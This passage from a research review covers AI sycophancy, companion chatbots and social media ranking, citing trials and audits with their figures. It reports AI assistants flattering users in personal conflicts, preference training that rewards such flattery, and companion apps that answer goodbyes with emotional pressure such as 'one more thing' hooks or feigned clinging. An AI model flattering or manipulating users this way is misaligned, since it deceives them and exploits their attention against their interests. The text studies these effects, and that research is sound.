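Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, publishing their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or critical model for eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering version changed their answers on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals in brackets.

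| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effect on willingness to make amends was much smaller for real conflicts. Judging by the percentages in the paper, average willingness fell from about 4.9 to 4.4, so people who had talked to the flattering model were still slightly inclined to make amends. The messages people wrote to the other person are more telling than their ratings. In them, 75% of those who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery.

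A warm tone made no difference to people's judgements. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling AI advice is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

A missing apology mainly hurts someone other than the user, so this is evidence of an externality as well as of harm to the user. But a missing apology is harmful only if the user owed one. Reddit readers had decided that the user did in the imagined conflicts. Nobody checked this for the real conflicts, and a person whose partner belittles them may need to hear that they did nothing wrong.

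The experiments also had no neutral assistant, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattery with neutral advice in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation, the flattering model had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them. Cheng and colleagues had also found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so an assistant may have to disagree openly to change anyone's mind.

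### What the ratings would teach a model

People in the live chat rated the flattering model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on the seven-point scale. They also trusted its ability 0.43 points more and its integrity 0.45 points more, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. Many described flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

A company that trains a model on ratings would record the higher score but nothing about the apology, because the person waiting for it doesn't rate the model. Ratings seem to have varied by about 1.4 points from person to person, judging by the paper's margin of error. If so, a randomly chosen user of the flattering model would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical model about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference in the earlier example of preference training, so even this modest gap in ratings could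 make a model noticeably more sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix assistants' flattery. They may be right about everyday flattery, but companies do respond when flattery embarrasses them publicly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the preference more directly by having 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking users which answer was most useful might therefore produce better training data than asking which assistant they liked. This might not be enough, since the people in Cheng and colleagues'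 experiments rated flattering answers as better.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that the outcomes that matter in personal advice, such as regret or progress towards a goal, appear long after the rating. A developer who wanted to train on these outcomes would have to follow up with users and would get far fewer data points.

### Three weeks of flattery

A single conversation can't show whether these effects build up. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, while a fourth group had no assistant. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

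People who used the flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, a fifth of a standard deviation. They also came 0.37 points closer to preferring AI over friends and family for advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by a machine makes human conversation seem worse by comparison. Their earlier experiment with 592 people fits this account. After one flattering conversation, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

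Several results count against a more alarming reading. The flattering assistant didn't reduce the time people spent with others, make them less intellectually humble or significantly inflate their opinion of themselves. Over the three weeks, it affected mood no differently from the other assistants. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The group without AI filled in surveys only at the start and end, so the reported difference could mean either that flattery lowered satisfaction or that neutral conversations raised it.

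The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations, which probably made them less absorbing than current products. But they all ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and later models may flatter less unless instructed otherwise.

### Wanting more of what people like less

An assistant can win people over by acting like a friend as well as by flattering them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the friendly approach in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the least relationship-seeking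 version was cold and formal.

The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. The first five rows use 100-point scales, and the last two use standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ.

| Outcome | Difference for warmer AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
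| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general well-being) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People found the warmer AI 11 points more engaging than the colder one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Developers who collect preferences from single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people like a warm assistant in the long run. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

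Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also occurs in addiction. They found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, and classified this as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warmer AI instead of a colder one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

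"Dependency" is a strong word for liking something a little less but feeling sadder about leaving it, which many people would also report at the end of a holiday. The health result is more informative because the intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely, at least within a month. It doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, and since the comparison is between two kinds of AI, it can't show whether having no AI would be better.

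People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics helped and discussing emotional subjects had no effect. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group.

The trial also tested personalisation by giving some assistants access to the user's earlier chats. People noticed, but they didn't like the assistant more, and it had no effect on their health. Memory did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend. These results are reassuring about memory by itself, but the trial didn't measure whether memory made the assistant agree with people more, which it did in tests of other models.

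### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

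The assigned conditions give better evidence, and their effects were small and mixed. On a four-point loneliness scale, people using the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower than those using text, and people having personal conversations scored 0.03 points higher than those free to choose their topic. Personal conversations reduced emotional dependence by 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

People used the engaging voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet text users reported more dependence. This fits poorly with the view that a more engaging assistant must be worse for people. But the comparison controls for daily use, and because the voice increased use, the comparison may leave out some of the voice's effect.

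Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible because every group had a chatbot.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companies that make AI companion apps often earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They held 200 short conversations with each app, ended each one with a farewell, and checked whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

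It did so 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for mental wellness, never did. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye to it. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

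| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

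Every kind of pressure kept people talking longer. They stayed out of curiosity or sent more messages because they were angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who carried on, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation.

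This is clear evidence that engagement can rise without any gain in enjoyment. The hint is the most worrying tactic because it added the most time and did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. A company might therefore adopt it even if it tracked long-term use as well as session length. The harm from a single goodbye is small, at less than a minute and a half of added time. It is unknown whether the tactic keeps working with repeated use or becomes so annoying that people leave.

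The audit also can't show why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to the commercial incentive, and Flourish's clean record fits that explanation. But many of these apps offer characters for role-play, and a language model that has learned from romantic fiction could produce a clinging lover without being trained to retain users.

### Loneliness and the alternatives

Many people who use AI for company say that it helps them. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults in romantic relationships with an AI thought the relationship had been good for them. One said that her companion had made her more emotionally stable and better at taking her medication. Another was unsure whether her companion had given her the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear", but felt that he had helped. These reports show that people value the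 relationships, but they can't know how they would have felt without them.

Experiments have also found some benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube or journaling did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came from feeling heard. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion app reported better emotional and general well-being than those who didn't.

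A more recent trial was less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that its researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But the review notes that the paired students had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage. These results can all be correct if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but doesn't provide what a new acquaintance does.

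The advice people accept from an AI can also differ from the advice that helps them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Anderson and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that following the advice did not improve people's well-being. However, *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

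Taking assistants away is the most direct test of what they displace. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) reports that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely than a control group, with a coefficient of −0.10. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the difference was −0.16. Most of them (84.4%) had mainly used AI for productivity, not for company. They asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI, which led to more contact.

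Both results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and people who know they are giving something up may expect to feel different. If the finding holds up, even a useful assistant that never flatters could make people lonelier, because they would no longer need to ask a colleague. The colleague would also lose some company, but might welcome fewer interruptions.

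## Studies of social media feeds

In the worked example, one angry reply led to more provocative posts in Ana's feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the feeds of 715 American X users in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026).

### Values, likes and replies

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study whose participants installed a browser extension in September and October 2024. The extension collected each person's "Following" feed on X, which contains posts from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. Participants also completed a standard psychological survey of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then measured which of these values the posts in each feed expressed.

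If someone cares a lot about nature and little about tradition, but posts about protecting nature are rarer and posts about tradition more common in their For You feed than in their Following feed, the algorithm is amplifying values that conflict with theirs. Across the sample, the values people held and the values the algorithm amplified were negatively correlated. The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, so the mismatch came from the algorithm's selection. Posts that conflict with a user's values are more likely than others to be amplified, but they don't necessarily make up most of the For You feed.

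*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the research team's own account in Fast Company Middle East, reports that X's algorithm most favoured posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. The algorithm was most likely to push down posts about caring for others, including distant strangers, and about reliability or the environment.

To explain its results, the team notes that people mostly liked posts that fitted their values but often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes.

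Replies are rare, but they can contribute much of a post's score. In a rough calculation where a reply counts 10 times as much as a like, as in the weights X published in August 2026, and all other interactions are likes, replies contribute about 42% of an average post's score. The weights in autumn 2024 may have been different.

The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In its article, the team attributes this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which pushes the algorithm further in the wrong direction. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that another reason might be that X has more right-wing content.

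Because the study is observational, it can't rule out that users' feeds influenced their replies, rather than the reverse. If X showed everyone more posts about tradition and order for some unrelated reason, Democrats would see more posts they disagreed with and have more of them to reply to. Their replies would then resemble their feeds even if replies had no effect on what the algorithm showed them. To separate the two explanations, X could stop using replies to choose posts for a random group of users and see whether their feeds came closer to their values.

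### The reply from X's former head of product

Nikita Bier, who used to run product development at X, responded on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". He said predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry, and that the company had known angry replies led to people seeing more of it. In July, X therefore multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend. Bier claimed this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

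His reply supports the team's explanation of what happened in 2024, because he has access to X's internal data and confirmed the mechanism that outsiders could only infer. His claim that X has fixed the problem is harder to assess. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes his announcement of what seems to be the same change, which he called a "small tweak" at the time. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* notes that X had not disclosed how strong the boost was or how it would measure success.

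No outside researcher appears to have tested Bier's figure. An X user named Mick read a later release of the code with AI help and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a reply between people who follow each other is worth 20 points and a like 0.708. Even if those numbers are right, nobody can tell from the code how much ragebait people see. Measuring that would require collecting feeds again, as Epstein and colleagues did in 2024.

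In Ana's example, the boost could move her friend's photo above the stranger's provocative post. A reply to a friend's post is now worth 150 instead of 10, so the photo scores 0.10 + 150 × 0.01 = 1.60, compared with 0.82 for the provocative post. But the formula still gives angry and kind replies the same weight, so the provocative post would score about 12 if a friend had written it.

### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

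What people want to read doesn't always match their values. Someone who cares about forests, for example, may want to hear about a plan to cut one down, even from a person who supports it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* avoids inferring what people want to read from their values by asking them about each post.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. A browser extension hid the feed during collection. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

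The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

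If the ratings follow bell curves, an effect of 0.47 means that a random tweet the algorithm selected would express more anger than a random recent one roughly 63% of the time. For partisanship and hostility, the figure is about 57%. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets.

Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel more of all four emotions the survey covered: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the tweets to leave people happier and calmer, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Engagement ranking seems to select for strong emotions in general, which would explain why many people enjoy a feed that also upsets them.

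The survey measured satisfaction by asking people, about each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. At least for politics, then, people's stated preferences did not match how they spent their time. A defender of revealed preference could reply that people are reluctant to admit they enjoy political arguments, and that Twitter let them switch to the chronological feed at any time.

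The researchers also built a third feed from the collected tweets that each person valued most. This ranking by stated preferences reduced hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers. The two effects could be connected, since a user who gives low ratings to opponents' tweets gets a calmer feed partly because fewer opponents appear in it. Epstein, speaking to 404 Media, raised the same concern about feeds that match users' values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues had already developed that approach in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

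This study was an audit in which every participant rated tweets from both feeds. It measured their immediate reactions, not the effects of using one feed for several weeks. To measure those effects, researchers have to assign people to a feed at random.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. They paid each person $2.50 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and complete a second survey. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, which was possible because any user could choose between the two feeds.

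Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

The table shows the results in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the significant ones.

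| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
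| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, but didn't change which party they supported or how they felt about the other one. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off would have lowered the index by about the same amount if it had simply reversed this effect, but the index rose by 0.02. Judging by the published p-value, the margin of error was only about 0.04 either way, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

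The well-being result bears on whether people who use a feed more are better off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm used X more, but their life satisfaction and happiness did not measurably change. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.07, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. A small average effect, or a large effect on a few people, is still possible.

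### How the feed may have changed opinions

A browser extension saved the first 100 posts in participants' algorithmic and chronological feeds, for 784 people at the start of the study and 599 at the end. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, against 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1%, against 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33%, against 32%).

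People who switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds, which the algorithm didn't control, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. When the researchers turned the algorithm off for people who had been using it, those people kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see many of the same people. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects.

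The average answers in the four groups are consistent with this account.

| Feed before → feed during the study | Investigating Trump is unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky views |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks with the algorithm, new users reached about the same level as people who had been using it all along, as we would expect if the algorithm changed opinions within weeks and the change persisted. But old and new users were not randomly assigned to those groups, and people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. People who choose their own feed settings may also react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry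 after adjusting for demographic differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality.

The amount of conservative material doesn't explain the change in opinion very well. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised conservative posts from 5.4% to 9.3% of political content, yet their opinions hardly moved. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they seem to account for most of the change in opinion. Conservative arguments may persuade mainly people who already lean conservative. Or the source of the posts may have mattered more than their political leaning, since the algorithm replaced news reports with activists' posts, mostly from the user's own side. The sample was too small to test differences between parties reliably.

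These figures may help explain the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found a year later. The algorithm favoured conservative posts for users in both parties, which by itself would conflict more with Democrats' values. Learning from angry replies could have added to this conflict, but it need not explain the whole difference between the parties.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow, which is a preference shift in a real product. But this isn't evidence of user tampering, since X's system could have promoted activists because their posts attracted replies, and changed users only as a side effect. A change of opinion also isn't necessarily a harm. Someone who reads a good argument about inflation and comes to think the issue matters more may be glad to have read it. The loss of news reports is a reason for concern, but the study didn't measure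 whether people became better or worse informed.

### Why the Meta experiments found no political effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. In the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the political scientist Andy Guess discusses this and related experiments. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds didn't detectably change their opinions either, and posts from like-minded sources were common but not polarising.

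These results are consistent with the experiment on X. The Meta researchers tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off, and X's users also showed no change in that case. The changes on X came when the algorithm was switched on for people who hadn't been using it. The two studies also agree on polarisation, which didn't change on X whether the algorithm was switched on or off.

That question would have been difficult to answer on Facebook, because nearly everyone there had already used an algorithmic feed for years. Researchers could randomly assign new accounts to different feeds, or give the algorithm to people who use a chronological feed and remove it after seven weeks. If those people's opinions stayed where the algorithm had moved them, that would confirm the persistence that Gauthier and colleagues infer from two separate groups.

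Evidence from people who leave a platform gives their explanation some support. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation removes the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm, so it should have effects that a change of ranking does not. But it also removes everything else about Facebook, including arguments with relatives.

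Meta's feed may also have been unusual during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original study did not take these changes into account. If the algorithm was showing less misinformation than usual, the comparison with a chronological feed would have made it look less harmful than it normally was.

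This is a good objection to the study's conclusions about what people saw, but it would explain the lack of an effect on opinions only if the missing misinformation would have changed them. A later trial casts doubt on that. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), researchers reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media, political attitudes or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. But this trial also reduced content that people had already been exposed to, so it has the same limitation as switching off the algorithm.

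Differences between the platforms probably matter too. X is more political than Facebook or Instagram, and its algorithm favoured one side. An algorithm that promoted conservative posts to conservatives and liberal posts to liberals could influence many people without changing the average. X's tilt may predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content.

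The survey questions may also have played a part. Party loyalty is hard to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a recent criminal investigation or a foreign leader are less settled. However, other researchers did change people's feelings about political opponents by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed, a more targeted intervention than replacing one feed with another.

The result from X still needs replication. It depends on about 1,200 people, most of whom self-reported whether they kept to their assigned feed, and it comes from one summer on one platform. A company can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone, as Facebook did in 2020.

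### What ranking does to the people who post

All these trials compare people who use the same platform at the same time. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that the trials therefore miss a second effect. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn what spreads, and the material available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection.

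An invented example shows why a trial can't detect this. Suppose 20% of posts are angry on a platform with a chronological feed. The company introduces engagement ranking, and a year later, 30% of new posts are angry because posters have adapted. The algorithm also favours angry posts, so they make up 40% of what users see.

Researchers now switch some users back to the chronological feed. Angry posts make up 30% of what these users see and 40% of what everyone else sees, so the trial finds a difference of 10 percentage points. But introducing ranking raised the share by 20 points, from 20% to 40%. The trial misses half of this effect because that half reached both groups, and recruiting more participants would only make the 10-point estimate more precise.

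The change in supply is also an externality. When Ana replies to a provocative post, she affects her own feed and slightly increases the reward for writing such posts. People who never reply to them, or who use the chronological feed, still have to choose from what others have written. In Carvalho's simulated society, people copied whichever neighbours were doing best, so a recommender's effects also spread beyond the people it had matched.

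Posters probably respond to ranking. When YouTube relied on clicks in its early years, uploaders used misleading thumbnails to get them, and BuzzFeed complained that Facebook's 2018 change was rewarding an argument about race over its other work. Later releases of X's code suggest the same problem. According to Mick, X labels posts that seem designed to provoke replies, shares or clicks, and its documentation says that predicted replies to such posts don't count towards their ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active yet, because one switch was missing from the public code, but X would have had little reason to write it if people weren't already trying to attract replies this way.

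Individual posters can resist the pressure to write clickbait. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer on disinformation describes learning video editing, using trending audio and giving up evenings with her family to make reaction videos for Instagram. She still refuses to write clickbait, and one of her videos had 788 views after more than a week. If writers like her give up while less scrupulous ones carry on, clickbait will make up more of what is posted, even though nobody has changed their standards.

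The argument does not show how large these effects are, or that they are always harmful. Clementson's article is a commentary that draws on the mixed results from Meta and X without measuring supply itself. Chronological feeds also reward particular behaviour, since the easiest way to stay at the top of one is to post constantly. Ranking could make what people produce better or worse, depending on whether it favours careful work or anger.

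Henry Farrell argues in *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, published in Programmable Mutter, that social media is dangerous mainly because it distorts the public's collective understanding of itself, and less because it convinces individuals of false things. He tells readers to treat his claims with scepticism. Trials could test part of this by asking participants what they think other people believe, as well as what they believe themselves, but they would miss any distortion that affected the treatment and control groups equally.

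To measure changes in the supply of posts, researchers would have to randomise something other than an individual's feed. A platform could give different rankings to whole communities that have little contact with one another, then track what their members write over several months. It could also vary the audience for each person's angry and calm posts, then see which kind that person writes more of. Both experiments would probably need the company's cooperation, which Gauthier and colleagues did not need for their study.

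## Economic estimates of what users gain and lose

Economists measure what a buyer gains from a product by consumer surplus, the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. If Ana would have paid up to $150 for a chair and gets it for $100, her surplus is $50. A ranking raises her surplus if it leads her to a chair she values more or saves her time looking. The best evidence that personalisation benefits users relies on this measure, and most of that evidence comes from shopping.

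### Better matches in shops

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, analysed a large experiment in which an online retailer randomly gave some shoppers personalised product lists and others a common list of bestsellers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) identifies the retailer as Wayfair, which sells furniture. Shoppers with personalised lists searched more and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues then fitted a model of how people search to estimate the retailer's objectives and the effect on consumers. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but the personalised lists still raised consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may have good reason to serve shoppers well, because satisfied customers come back.

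Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe the gains in this experiment as uneven. People with common tastes probably gained least, because a bestseller list already puts what they want at the top. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that personalised recommendations add more to a public ranking when a product's value depends more on individual taste.

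*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a longer experiment at Wayfair, which compared personalised lists with bestseller lists for 9 million people over two years. People shown personalised lists were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy from the same product category again. Returning a product takes effort and usually means that the buyer has changed their mind, so fewer returns suggest that people were happier with their purchases. Small and niche sellers also benefited, because their products were 15% more likely to appear at the top of a page. Zuber works for Wayfair, but a retailer has little to gain from misjudging its own returns.

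The two researchers also estimated what shoppers lose when a web browser limits the data that Wayfair can use. In their model, deleting browsing history after seven days of inactivity, as Safari may do, reduces consumer surplus from $25 to $20. Blocking tracking across websites, as Chrome planned to do, reduces it to $18. Price-sensitive shoppers lose most, because they either leave sooner or settle for something worse. These figures leave out any value people place on privacy itself.

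### How choices become dollars

To get from purchases to dollars, economists need a model of choice. In the simplest standard one, the logit model, each person picks whichever option is worth most to them after subtracting its price, and buying nothing is always an option. The average surplus per visitor is then

surplus = −ln(share of visitors who buy nothing) / α,

where α measures how strongly a $1 price rise puts people off. Researchers estimate α by observing how purchases change when prices do.

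Suppose α is 0.05, and 20% of a shop's visitors buy a chair when they see the bestseller list. The average surplus is −ln(0.8)/0.05, or about $4.46. If personalised lists raise the share of buyers to 30%, the surplus is −ln(0.7)/0.05, or about $7.13, so personalisation is worth $2.67 per visitor.

The formula counts every additional purchase as a benefit. It would still give $2.67 if the personalised list raised sales by tempting people to buy chairs they later regretted. The models used in this research are richer and subtract the effort of searching, but they also infer what products are worth to people from their choices. Critics of engagement dispute this reliance on revealed preference. The models are therefore good for measuring whether a list helps people find what they are looking for, but poor for judging whether they should have wanted it.

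People buy more of whatever is at the top of the page, even when a shop arranges its products at random. This benefits them if the top position saves them effort, but may not if it merely catches their attention, and it is impossible to tell which from sales alone.

Greminger (2022) used such a model to compare rankings designed to raise revenue with the ranking that would be best for consumers. The revenue rankings often helped consumers too, and left them only slightly worse off than the best ranking would. By contrast, Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, a research paper for the UK government, found that commercially focused rankings led people to overspend, compared with either random rankings or ones designed for the consumer. The conclusions may differ because judging that someone overspent requires some standard other than the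 purchase itself.

### When sellers raise their prices

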